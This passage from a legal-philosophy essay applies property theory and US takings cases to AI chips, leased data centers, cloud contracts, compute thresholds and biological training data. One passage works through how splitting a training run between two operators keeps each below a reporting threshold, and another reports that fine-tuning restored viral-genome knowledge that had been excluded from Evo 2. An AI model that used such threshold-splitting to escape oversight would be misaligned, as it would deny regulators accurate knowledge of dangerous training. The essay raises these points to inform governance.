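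Chips also have far more uses than reactor fuel does. The Commission could reasonably require permission for every use of plutonium because there were few uses to consider. The same rule for chips would require permission to edit a film or run a payroll. A sensible law would therefore let owners use their chips freely, except for certain training runs. Such a law would be much closer to Honoré's ninth incident than to the law of reactor fuel.

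That exception could still take the form of a license, and whether it does matters a great deal when nobody knows how dangerous a run is. Anyone who relies on the prohibition of harmful use has to show that the use is harmful, whereas a reactor's owner has to give the regulator enough information to find that the public will have adequate protection. Ignorance therefore favors the owner under the prohibition and counts against him under a license. The director might complain that this is unfair when the danger is speculative. Congress took control of atomic energy in 1946 even though it admitted that the effects of civilian use "cannot now be determined", but by then everyone had seen what an atomic bomb could do. There has not yet been a comparable demonstration from a training run.

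Reactor fuel and AI chips also differ in when the license requirement arrives. A power company that bought fuel after 1964 knew it would need a license for every use, so the requirement took nothing from it. AI companies bought most of their chips under no such condition, and a licensing law passed now would apply to chips they had already been free to use for training.

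## Bump stocks and beachfront land: whether a ban on use takes something from the owner

If Congress passed a licensing law for chips that companies already own, the director would probably call it a taking. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". A company that wins such a case normally gets money, and the law stays in force, so the clause doesn't entitle anyone to go ahead with a dangerous training run. But the compensation could be large enough to deter a legislature from passing the law.

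According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), lawyers before 1922 generally thought the Takings Clause covered only seizures and measures that in practice drove owners out. That year Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation is also a taking if it "goes too far". Nobody has produced a formula for deciding when one does. Since *Penn Central* (1978), a case about New York City's protection of historic buildings, courts have usually weighed how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations on which he had invested, and what kind of action the government took. In some cases, though, they have asked whether the owner ever had the right he says the government took.

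### Two lots on the Isle of Palms

In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two lots near the beach on the Isle of Palms, a barrier island in South Carolina. He planned to build family houses, as the owners next door had done, and the law then allowed it. Two years later the state legislature banned new habitable buildings on a strip of coast that included both lots, because it thought construction there was eroding the beaches. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless and awarded Lucas more than $1.2 million. South Carolina's highest court reversed the award, reasoning that a state owes no compensation for stopping an owner from seriously harming the public.

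That reasoning is very close to Honoré's ninth incident, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that almost any restriction can be described as preventing harm. One person might say that the ban stops Lucas from damaging the coast, and another that it makes him keep a nature reserve at his own expense, depending on how much they care about beaches compared with houses. If a state could avoid paying owners just by describing a use as harmful, it could word its laws so that it never had to pay.

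Scalia's own rule was that a state must pay if it removes every economically beneficial use of someone's land, unless the banned use was "not part of his title to begin with". To show this, the state must identify principles of property and nuisance law under which the neighbors or the state could already have stopped Lucas in court, without a new statute. Scalia thought it unlikely that such principles would forbid ordinary houses, but he left the question to the South Carolina courts.

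Scalia gave two examples of owners who would get no compensation. One wants to fill in a lakebed, which would flood other people's land. The other owns a nuclear power plant and must remove it after someone discovers that it sits on an earthquake fault. The plant may have run safely for years without its owner knowing about the fault, but Scalia wrote that this use of the land "was always unlawful". So an owner can lack the right to use his property in a certain way because of a danger that nobody knew about when he bought it, even if the danger has not yet hurt anyone. If researchers found that a certain kind of training run was comparably dangerous, a court could reason the same way about the chips.

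The Court therefore kept a version of the ninth incident, but took its content from existing law instead of from the legislature's opinion of what is harmful. It also told judges to consider how much harm the use threatens, how valuable the use is, and how easily the owner or the government could avoid the harm. If similar owners have long done the same thing, that normally suggests no principle forbids it, although new knowledge can change this. Companies have openly trained large models for years, which would count in the director's favor until there was better evidence of danger.

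Legal Planet's *On This Date in History* (2020) calls the decision the property rights movement's greatest victory, but also "a false dawn". One reason to expect disappointment was that the rule applies only to regulations that take away all of a property's value, and few do. Even in this case, Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, found it odd that a beachfront lot should lose all its value because nobody may build on it.

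### Feathers and raisins

Scalia's rule covered land. He added that owners of personal property, meaning movable things such as cars and chips, can expect less protection because the state has traditionally had a great deal of control over commerce. He wrote that they should be aware that new regulation might make their property worthless.

This seems very unfavorable to the director, but Scalia qualified it by saying that it applies at least to things whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. A company earns money from its chips mainly by running them, so the statement may not apply to them. The land and buildings of a data center are real property, which the main rule covers.

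His example came from *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). Federal law forbade dealers to sell Native American artifacts containing eagle feathers, even if someone had legally collected the feathers before the law protected the birds. The dealers could keep the artifacts and transport them. The U.S. Supreme Court found no taking. It described ownership as a bundle of rights and held that an owner who has the full bundle does not suffer a taking when he loses one "strand", because the bundle must be considered as a whole. It also stressed that nobody had to surrender anything.

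The dealers complained that the ban was needlessly broad, since they could prove the age of many artifacts. The Court answered that the statute covered loose feathers too, that nobody could reliably tell an old feather from a new one, and that Congress was free to choose the method it thought most effective. If AI regulators can't yet tell a dangerous large training run from a safe one, they have a similar reason to ban both.

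The Court gave owners of raisins more protection than it had given owners of feathers. Under a program meant to keep the raisin market stable, growers had to give the government part of their crop in some years, including 47 percent of it in 2002–03. The Horne family turned away the government trucks sent to collect its share, and the government fined the family more than $680,000. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government must pay for a car that it takes just as it must pay for a house. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that Scalia's warning to owners of personal property concerned regulation. He reasoned that people may expect new rules about how they can use their property, but they do not expect the government to take it.

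### The bump stock owners

A bump stock is a sliding rifle stock that uses the gun's recoil to fire it repeatedly while the shooter keeps his finger still. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to kill 58 people and wound about 500. Congress had banned machine guns in 1986, except those people already lawfully owned. Between 2008 and 2017 the federal firearms agency (ATF) had issued ten letters stating that various bump stocks were not machine guns. In December 2018 it decided that bump stocks were machine guns. Owners had until March 26, 2019, to destroy them or hand them in, and anyone who kept one after that risked prosecution.

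Roy McCutchen and a gun shop destroyed their bump stocks and sued for compensation. The trial court dismissed their claim under the "police power", the government's general power to protect health and safety. Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law, raised a good objection to that ruling: even if the Las Vegas shooting showed that bump stocks are too dangerous to allow, the ban benefits the whole public, so it is unclear why McCutchen should bear the cost.

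The Federal Circuit did not answer this on appeal, but in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021) it pointed out a puzzle in the police power argument. The Supreme Court has said that "public use" extends as far as the police power does. If the government never had to pay when it used that power, it is hard to see which takings for public use would require compensation.

The appeals court ruled against the owners on a different ground, holding that their title had been "always inherently limited" by the 1986 ban. Their bump stocks did not exist before 1986, so nobody had ever owned one free of that ban. The ATF letters did not help the owners, because the agency had warned in its public handbook that it might change a classification that turned out to be wrong.

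The court's reasoning depended on two features of the case. First, the owners had accepted, for the purposes of their case, that ATF was now reading the 1986 statute correctly. Second, the statute was specific: it defined a machine gun by how it fires. The court said that a statute that states a broad goal and leaves an agency to regulate later does not limit an owner's title in the same way. A law that merely told an agency to "keep AI safe" would therefore be a poor basis for telling companies ten years later that they had never had the right to carry out a certain training run.

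Judge Evan Wallach agreed that the owners should lose but would have relied on the police power. He worried that the majority's approach might give "dangerous and unusual weapons" protections that the Supreme Court had designed mainly for land.

### After *Cargill*

On June 14, 2024, the Supreme Court held in *Garland v. Cargill* that ATF had misread the statute. Six justices concluded that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because it still fires only one shot for each function of the trigger (Vadum, 2024). The 1986 ban had therefore never covered bump stocks, so it had not limited the owners' title as the Federal Circuit had found.

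Other owners then revived a case they had lost alongside McCutchen's. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States* (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2025), the government argued that its rule had merely explained existing law. Judge Loren Smith replied that this would mean nearly every owner had already been a felon, whereas ATF had promised that the rule would criminalize only future possession. He held that the rule created a new duty, and that an order to destroy or surrender property can be a physical taking even if no official ever touches it. The government also dropped its police power argument. A month later, in *Lane v. The United States* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas), another judge let the owner of three bump stocks go ahead with his claim because the rule had removed "several critical sticks from the bundle of property rights".

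The largest claim came from Slide Fire, a manufacturer that had destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States* (2026), Smith of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims let that claim proceed too, along with a claim that the rule had taken the company's patents by making them useless. All these rulings concern whether the owners' claims can proceed, and none awards compensation.

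The ruling on patents could matter a great deal to AI companies, which might argue that a training ban had taken their patents and secret methods as well as the value of their chips. But the ruling seems mistaken. A patent lets its holder stop others from making the invention. Smith inferred that the holder also has a right not to be prevented from using the invention himself, which confuses two of the rights that Hohfeld distinguished. Slide Fire could have kept its claim against copiers while losing the liberty to make bump stocks.

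*Cargill* rejected the premise of *McCutchen* but left its principle intact. If a valid and specific law already forbids people to possess something, a person who acquires it later still has no right to keep it. This principle would apply to AI compute only if the law actually contained the ban when the owner acquired the compute. If an agency interpreted an old statute about dangerous products as banning large training runs, the government might avoid paying compensation for a few years, but owners could seek it if the Supreme Court rejected that interpretation.

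### A ban on the largest training runs

Suppose Congress forbids everyone to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation. The director's company owns chips that were worth $1 billion before the ban and are worth $700 million after it, because buyers can now use them only for smaller training runs and other work.

A court that follows *Lucas* would find a loss of 30 percent. Even a 95 percent loss would not fall under the total-loss rule, as the U.S. Court of Federal Claims notes in discussing a later Supreme Court decision. Nor could the director argue that he has lost 100 percent of a separate right to do very large training runs, because *Andrus* requires the court to consider the whole bundle of rights. If the court considered that right alone, every ban would be a total taking of the right to do whatever it banned.

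The court would then weigh the three *Penn Central* factors. The loss is large in dollars but leaves the company with most of its value. The company bought the chips expecting to train on them, but it couldn't be sure that governments would never object. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a California bill that used such a threshold to define frontier models, which the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. Finally, the ban lets the company keep the chips and applies to everyone. The director would probably lose. *TakeTok* reaches the same conclusion about bans on foreign web services like TikTok, though it warns that the Supreme Court has given little guidance on the test.

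So the government could win without showing that dangerous training was never part of the company's title. Whether it was part of the title matters only if the ban would otherwise be a taking, for instance because it left a data center with no profitable use. The threshold would then be weak evidence that the title excluded such training. The article on thresholds recommends them for picking out potentially risky models for further scrutiny, and a run can deserve scrutiny without being nearly as dangerous as a nuclear reactor on a fault line.

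Defenders of full liberal ownership would say that the public owes the director nothing for runs that would have violated other people's rights, but most would think he has at least some claim to payment for harmless ones. Under Nozick's rule of compensation, he would probably get nothing, since he still has other profitable work. So in practice, these defenders disagree with the court about harmless runs above the threshold, and it may be impossible to identify those.

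Bundle theory leaves constitutional law to decide whether the owner must be paid. The bundle metaphor doesn't help decide this either, because courts have used it on both sides. The dealers in *Andrus* lost one strand of the bundle and got no compensation, while the Texas judge thought that losing several strands might be enough for a taking. Neither court explained how to count strands. The right to sell could be one strand, or it could be divided into the rights to sell to collectors, museums and tourists.

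### Banning one use after another

Epstein's worry about government discretion applies here too, because a government that can forbid the largest training runs without compensating the owners might go on to declare every other use harmful. Holmes had a similar fear in 1922, when he wrote that people would naturally keep extending such limits until private property disappeared.

Scalia's answer was to move the final decision from the legislature to the courts. When a ban removes all the value of land, the state can't just declare that the use is against the public interest. It has to prove its case much as it would if it sued to stop a nuisance. This seems right, because a government that saves money by finding a use harmful should not be the only judge of whether it is. Scalia also counted public nuisance among the relevant principles, so the state could act for people who own nothing near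 the data center.

But this protects chips less than it protects land, because of what Scalia said about personal property. The protection also depends on what judges take to be part of title. Kennedy noticed that this reasoning is partly circular, because the Constitution protects an owner's reasonable expectations, and those depend partly on what courts have let governments do. He thought some circularity was tolerable, since expectations also rest on customs that everyone can recognize. There are plenty of such customs for beach houses but hardly any for training runs of a size that nobody could attempt a few years ago, so a court would have more freedom to decide either way about training runs.

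*McCutchen* also leaves legislatures a way around the problem. If Congress passed a specific ban today, chips made next year would arrive with the limit already in their owners' title. By passing more such bans, Congress could eventually leave new chips with very few permitted uses without ever owing their owners compensation. These owners would have a much weaker complaint than Lucas had, because they would know about the limits and could pay less for the chips. Those who still thought the bans foolish or oppressive would need some other argument against them. *Governing AI R&D (2025)* examines several that companies are likely to try, based on free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. States can also add their own protections, as Montana has by requiring strict judicial review of limits on computing.

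The chips that companies already own are harder to deal with. In 1986 Congress let people keep the machine guns they had, which the U.S. Court of Federal Claims attributes partly to a wish to avoid paying large amounts of compensation. A similar exemption for existing chips would be cheap, but it would let their current owners do the runs that worried Congress.

The blog's question about McCutchen also applies to these owners, since they would bear the losses resulting from what the public had learned about AI. But their case is weaker than his, because he bought a device that a federal agency had repeatedly classified as legal. A company like Anthropic, which publishes assessments of the catastrophic risks from its models, can't easily claim it never expected them to be restricted.

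### An order to hand over the chips

If Congress ordered companies to surrender their most powerful chips, the order would look like a taking under *Horne*, whatever its effect on their profits. The same would be true if Congress told the companies to destroy the chips instead. The theories agree much more closely here. A defender of full liberal ownership would say that the companies have lost everything they owned in the chips, and a bundle theorist would say that they have lost the whole bundle of rights.

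The government couldn't avoid compensating the company for its chips by proving that its title never included a right to do dangerous training, because Honoré's prohibition of harmful use doesn't limit possession. Owning a kitchen knife never included a right to stab anyone, but the police still can't take everyone's knives without paying for them. The government would need to show that the company's title was already subject to a limit on possessing such chips, like the one the Federal Circuit thought it had found for bump stocks.

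The police power might still let the government avoid paying compensation. The Federal Circuit left open whether the government must pay when it newly bans possession of something dangerous, and Wallach would have said it need not. The government gave up this argument in the revived cases, but it was then defending a rule that Congress had never authorized, and an Act of Congress would not have that defect. Even so, it would be hard to persuade a court that chips are contraband when hospitals and film studios can use the same ones.

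If the government has to pay, it normally owes the market value at the time of the taking. In the example, that was $1 billion before the training ban and $700 million after it. A legislature could therefore pay less by banning the training first and ordering the surrender once the price had fallen, though a court might well treat the two laws as a single scheme.

The case for compensating the owner is stronger still if the government wants the property for the income it can produce. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to expropriate AI companies would violate the Takings Clause. Sanders defends the plan by arguing that AI was built from humanity's collective knowledge. His argument concerns who deserves the profits, and it would apply equally to a perfectly safe model.

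The government would also have to work out whom to pay. The dealer RW Arms held 73,000 bump stocks and sued for their value. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims found that RW Arms was selling them on consignment and that Slide Fire still owned them. If a ban stopped an AI developer from training on rented chips, the compensation for the chips could likewise go to their owner instead of the developer.

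## A training run on rented chips and licensed data: who owns what and who is bound

AI companies rent much of the hardware they train on, and the owner is often a company that investors created only to own it. A director who says "These are my chips, so I may train what I like" may therefore be wrong about who owns the chips.

Anthropic's newest computing capacity is a good example because the companies involved have published a lot about it. Apollo (2026), the investment firm leading the financing, says the capacity is for training and inference (running finished models). According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the company AI XPV Platform is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a supplier that gains when customers install more of these chips, has promised to cover part of the lenders'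 losses if Anthropic stops paying. It could then take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

Other companies own the buildings. At Lake Mariner, one of five sites, project companies sponsored by the developer TeraWulf own them. A cloud company called Fluidstack rents the buildings for ten years, with two options to extend by five, and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. TeraWulf's lease papers describe a longer chain, in which a landowner leases about 43.5 acres to a tenant, the tenant leases them to a subtenant, and the subtenant leases data center space to Fluidstack as "sub-subtenant". For another of the sites, in Louisiana, Hut 8 (2025) announced a 15-year lease worth $7 billion. 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center* states that Anthropic will use Fluidstack's machines there to train and run its language models.

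Suppose the director's lab rents chips on terms like those at Lake Mariner and trains a large model on text and scientific data licensed from publishers. One company owns the chips, a landlord owns the building, an operator runs the site, and the lab decides what to train.

### Eleven incidents, four companies

Honoré's essay allows for this kind of division. He thought the right to manage consisted mainly of powers to let others use a thing and to limit that permission. The owner of a deck chair can lend it to a friend and tell her to keep it out of the rain. Honoré also discussed split ownership, in which different people hold different incidents. In a trust, for example, one person manages the property and another gets the benefit.

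The table divides the incidents for the director's training run.

| Incident | The chips | The building |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | Operator houses them for the lab | Operator, under its lease |
| Use | Lab, for five years | Operator, on the lab's behalf |
| Management | Chip company chooses the tenant; lab chooses what to run | Landlord chooses the tenant; operator runs the site |
| Income | Chip company collects rent; lab earns money from its models | Landlord collects rent; operator charges the lab |
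| Capital | Chip company, within its loan terms | Landlord, within its loan terms |
| Security | Chip company as owner; lab for the length of its lease | Landlord as owner; operator for the length of its lease |
| Transmissibility | Chip company, subject to the lease and the loans | Landlord, subject to the lease and the loans |
| Absence of term | Chip company | Landlord |
| Prohibition of harmful use | Lab; perhaps also the chip company | Operator; perhaps also the landlord |
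| Liability to execution | Lenders can claim the racks | Lenders can claim the building |
| Residuary character | Chip company gets the racks back | Landlord gets the building back |

During the five-year lease, which is a long time in the life of an AI chip, someone other than the chip company decides everything the chips do. Most people would still call the chip company the owner, since it gets the racks back when the lease ends.

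Even accountants can find it hard to decide whether a deal is a lease. Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to pay nearly $20 billion under three chip leases with funds run by the investment firm Valor. According to crypto.news, PwC's auditors concluded that these deals "were loans in substance, not leases". On that view, xAI resembles someone who has bought a car on credit. State Street describes one of the Valor deals in a document for fund investors, who are even further removed from the chips. A saver whose fund holds some of the debt has a financial interest in the chips, but nobody would expect her to find out what xAI trains on them.

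We can apply Honoré's ninth incident, the prohibition of harmful use, without deciding who the "real" owner is. It is a condition on using and managing a thing, so it naturally applies to whoever does either. For the director's run, that is overwhelmingly the lab. The saver does neither, so the condition doesn't apply to her. The chip company is a harder case because it kept one part of management, choosing the tenant and agreeing to the terms.

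### Whether an owner can license harm

If the ban on harmful training is a background constraint, it binds the lab first, because the lab carries out the training. It doesn't matter that the lab rents the chips, just as it wouldn't have mattered if Paul had stabbed Mary with a borrowed knife.

As an incident of ownership, the prohibition of harmful use seems to bind the chip company as well. An owner is not free to use chips in ways that endanger other people, and nobody can grant a freedom he lacks, so the owner cannot give a tenant the freedom to use them in those ways. Lawyers have a similar maxim about title, which is why a thief cannot make a buyer the owner of a stolen bicycle.

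The second premise is false as it stands. A man who never learned to drive can inherit a car and lend it to a friend who has a license. He isn't free to drive it on the road himself, but his permission makes her free to do so.

In Honoré's account of management, the owner has powers of "licensing acts which would otherwise be unlawful". Without permission, a friend who drove the owner's car would be taking it unlawfully. His permission ends the duty she owed him to leave the car alone. It doesn't change what she owes pedestrians or transfer any of his own freedom to her.

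We can repair the argument by changing the premise to say that a person can waive only the duties others owe to him. Nozick's boxers could agree to a fight because each was waiving his own claim against being hit. The lab owes the public a duty not to endanger it, so the chip company cannot waive that duty, and the lease does not change it.

This version seems sound, and it doesn't depend on the ninth incident. Waldron and exclusion theorists could accept it, and so could bundle theorists if the law in question recognizes the duty. If the director's lab endangers people, it cannot use its lease as a defense, however generous the terms.

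But the repaired argument doesn't show that the chip company did anything wrong by signing the lease. If I tell Paul he may stab Mary with my knife, my permission gives him no right to do so, and my wrong is helping him. Honoré can say that I exceeded my powers as the knife's owner, while Waldron can say that I broke the duty everyone has not to assist in a stabbing, which I would also have broken by holding the door for him. On either account, the chip company acts wrongly if it goes ahead with the lease knowing that the lab is planning something terrible.

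### An owner who does not know what the tenant runs

The chip company probably doesn't know what the lab is planning. It borrows money, buys racks of chips and rents them out. The operator runs the machines, but its contract may forbid it to inspect what the lab does on them.

Under its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, the cloud company CoreWeave supplies "bare metal", meaning machines on which the customer installs and runs its own software. CoreWeave may not access OpenAI's data except as the law requires, and it has "no obligation (or right)" to assess the data to determine which legal requirements apply. OpenAI is solely responsible for what happens in its part of the system and promises to obey all applicable laws.

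One could hold the owner responsible anyway. In New York, a car's owner is liable for the negligence of anyone who drives it with his permission, even if he had no reason to worry about the driver. In 2005, however, Congress stopped states from applying such rules to rental companies that were not at fault. A company that rents out chips could reasonably ask for the same treatment, since it also rents to strangers and can't supervise every customer.

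A car rental company still should not give the keys to someone who is visibly drunk. American courts call it negligent entrustment to supply a thing to someone when you know, or should know, that he is likely to endanger people with it. The comparable duty for a chip company would be to ask who the tenant is, what size of model it means to train, and whether it has a credible plan for keeping the model under control. If the tenant refused to answer, the company would have a reason not to sign the lease.

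The duty applies to anyone who controls access to the thing, owner or not. The operator owns none of the racks, yet it would be at least as blameworthy as their owner for admitting an obviously dangerous customer. This again counts in favor of Waldron's view. Ownership adds opportunities to prevent harmful use, since the chip company can refuse to lease or write conditions into the lease.

A chip owner who promises not to look at what a customer is doing is like a landlord who agrees never to open the door of a rented garage. If the tenant builds bombs there, the landlord's ignorance is a poor excuse, because he agreed to it. But AI companies have a respectable reason for wanting such promises. An operator that can read the customer's files gives a thief one more way to get the weights, and secrecy is part of keeping a dangerous model safe.

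Even if an operator looked, it might not learn much about how a customer uses its chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsolved how to classify what a computer is being used for, how to verify that use, and how to enforce limits on it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, however, describes computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. Both claims can be true if the second is about quantity. An operator can see that a customer has kept 50,000 chips busy for two months, but it is much harder to see whether the resulting model will help people design medicines or attack power stations.

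Not knowing what the lab trained is often a fair excuse for the chip company, but not knowing who the lab was or roughly how much computing it wanted is not. If the ninth incident, the prohibition of harmful use, binds owners of rented chips at all, it most plausibly requires them to know those two things. The duty to inspect the model itself belongs with the lab, which built it and can open the files.

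### What cloud contracts forbid

Cloud companies' published terms forbid some harmful uses. Fluidstack's *Acceptable Use* policy bars use for any unlawful purpose. The July 2025 policy of Google Cloud (2025) bars customers from violating other people's legal rights and from promoting violence that can cause death or serious harm. Such terms mostly repeat existing legal prohibitions, so they add little if the law doesn't cover a dangerous training run.

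Some providers keep more discretion. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) reserves a right to act against uses that the company judges to fall within the policy, even if the policy doesn't describe them. OpenAI got much better terms, under which CoreWeave may suspend its service only on a short list of grounds, such as planned maintenance, a court order or a binding demand from a regulator. CoreWeave must then tell OpenAI about the problem where the law allows, and if the cause is a law enforcement order, it must cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests to challenge it. This is understandable, because no lab would want months of training to depend on its provider's opinions. But it means that CoreWeave has given up nearly all the power an owner would need to stop a harmful use on its own judgment, although it can still obey a government that orders it to stop.

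Elon Musk has claimed a much broader power for SpaceX, writing on X that it could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two data centers, Colossus and Colossus II, according to SpaceX's filing with securities regulators (quoted in Willison, 2026).

This clause is very nearly Honoré's ninth incident written into a lease. Its legal force is unclear. Fortune (2026) notes that the clause did not appear in the formal press release, and Willison supposes that Musk would decide what counts as harming humanity. According to the filing, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could leave over any disagreement, but that is a long time to wait if a model is doing serious damage.

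Even a well-drafted clause of this kind would give the public very little protection. In Hohfeld's terms, SpaceX would have a power to withdraw the chips, but the people in danger would have no claim that it use that power. The two companies could also agree to delete the clause whenever doing so would make them both more money.

### Where the law puts the duty

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, much as banks identify people who open accounts, and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identification requirement rested on a 2021 executive order, and the reporting requirement on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The 2021 order survived, but a proposed rule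 is not binding. It also would not have covered a dangerous training run by an American lab. Export rules limit some foreign customers' access to chips, but for other reasons.

The main laws on frontier AI impose duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes fine-tuning, which is later training that adjusts a finished model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same computing threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

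The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks and protect the model against theft.

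The duties under these laws don't depend on who owns the chips. According to its filing, SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while renting out capacity there to Anthropic. If Grok 5 passes the threshold, SpaceX has a developer's duties for that model but not for whatever Anthropic runs in the same building, even though SpaceX owns the site. The laws are property-independent rules in Harris's sense, so the director's lab can't escape SB 53 by renting chips, as it could escape a ban that applied only to owners.

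Choosing the developer also makes practical sense, because only the developer is sure to know how much computation a model's training used in total. If each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> a second, so they pass the European threshold in about six days and the American one in about 58. Now suppose the developer splits the training of one model between two operators, using 50,000 chips at each for 40 days. Each operator sees about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the American threshold, but the total is nearly 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above it.

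Lawmakers have sometimes tried to put duties on the people who hold the chips. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a model the bill covered, to ask whether they intended to train one, and to be able to shut them off. Biden's 2023 order went further in one respect by directing the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster above a certain size report its location and computing power, even if they never trained anything on it. That duty, though limited to reporting, is a good example of what a duty on owners as such might look like.

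### Whether anyone owns the data

The lab may not own its training data either, and it is doubtful whether anyone does.

In *Oxford v Moss*, an English case from 1978, a student at Liverpool University had got hold of the proof of an exam paper. He meant to read it and put it back, so the prosecution could not easily argue that he had stolen the paper and instead accused him of stealing the information. The university still had the questions, but they were not much use for an exam once he had seen them. The court held that confidential information was not property that anyone could steal.

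A thousand labs can train on the same dataset at once without getting in each other's way, whereas a rack of chips that one lab is using is unavailable to others, so somebody has to decide whose turn it is. Data therefore lacks one of the usual reasons for giving a thing an owner, although people who spend money collecting it may still want some protection for it.

Contracts do name owners of data. CoreWeave's agreement makes OpenAI the "sole and exclusive owner" of the material OpenAI stores or creates on CoreWeave's machines, which would include model weights. But the clause applies only between those two companies, so it stops CoreWeave from claiming the files but can't make OpenAI the owner of a newspaper's archive among them.

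The newspaper's main right is copyright, which is a claim that others not copy the work without permission, not a liberty to use it. A novelist who libels her neighbor holds the copyright in the libel and can stop others from printing it, but she isn't free to publish it herself. Judge Smith overlooked this distinction between a claim and a liberty when he ruled on Slide Fire's bump stock patents.

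A license to train on the archive therefore works like the loan of the car, in that it ends a duty the lab owed to the publisher and leaves its other duties in place. Sometimes the lab may not need a license. In June 2025, in a case authors had brought against Anthropic, federal judge William Alsup held that training on books the company had lawfully bought was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. If he was right, authors have no copyright claim against that kind of training. That alone wouldn't permit the lab to train a dangerous model on their books, because the people the model endangers never relied on copyright for protection.

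Copyright also does not cover much of the data that matters most for safety. In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled against a telephone company that claimed copyright in its directory listings, holding that facts cannot be copyrighted. In 2013 it held that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented, even when isolated. So under American copyright and patent law, nobody owns the genome of a natural virus.

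### Virus genomes

Honoré asserted his ninth incident of ownership, the prohibition of harmful use, only for material objects, and viruses show why that limit matters. By international agreement, only two laboratories keep the smallpox virus, but its genome, a text of roughly 186,000 letters, has been in public databases since the 1990s. American rules on dangerous pathogens cover DNA that can produce certain infectious viruses, but not a downloaded text of the same sequence.

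For a long time this was a fairly sensible place to draw the line, because turning the letters into a virus takes a good deal of skill. AI models trained on genomes make it harder to defend. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in February 2025, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter, much as a language model predicts words. In September 2025 researchers at Arc and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that sixteen of the designs worked. These viruses can't infect people, but the result shows why somebody might not want a model to be trained on influenza genomes.

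The makers of Evo 2 had anticipated this. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including plants, animals and people), then checked that the model was bad at predicting such viruses. EvolutionaryScale removed the sequences of viruses and certain dangerous agents from the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3.

The Arc Institute's decision to leave out the viral genomes makes good sense as an attempt to comply with Waldron's background constraint. Describing it as respect for a limit on ownership would be strained, because the institute did not own the genomes and would not have acquired them by including them. It had the same access to them as everyone else, and it chose not to use them because of what a model might learn.

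The data exclusion was also fragile, because the Arc Institute published the model's weights and anyone could continue the training. Later in 2025, James Black and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. The model got better at predicting human viruses outside that set. This is well short of designing a pandemic, but it shows that leaving data out of a published model protects people only until someone trains the model on that data.

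A model like Evo 2 falls below the compute thresholds in the laws on frontier AI. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each letter of training data. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, so its training took about 6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the American ones. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 exceeded that about twentyfold, but the order was revoked before the model came out.

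If computing power is a poor guide to the danger, restricting the data is a natural alternative. In February 2026, researchers writing in *Science* proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels", modeled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Most biological data would stay open, and the tightest rules would apply to the small part from which a model could learn most about making a pathogen more dangerous.

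The proposal is more promising than trying to find each genome's owner and hold him to the prohibition of harmful use. It regulates access, so it can bind a university, a company or a lone researcher in the same way. A holder of restricted data would have to keep other people out for their protection rather than his own benefit, which makes him a steward of the data in the sense that Quincy was of the Constitution. The rules also address the right act, which is sharing the data, because a holder may study it for years without hurting anyone and then do all the harm by emailing a copy.

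Limits on access to data will work much better for new measurements than for old ones. A laboratory that finds out next year which mutations help a virus spread between people can still decide who sees the results. The smallpox genome is already public, so nobody can make that decision about it now, whereas a chip company can take back its racks when the lease ends.

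## Chip controls and a proposed treaty: owners who keep the chips and lose some uses

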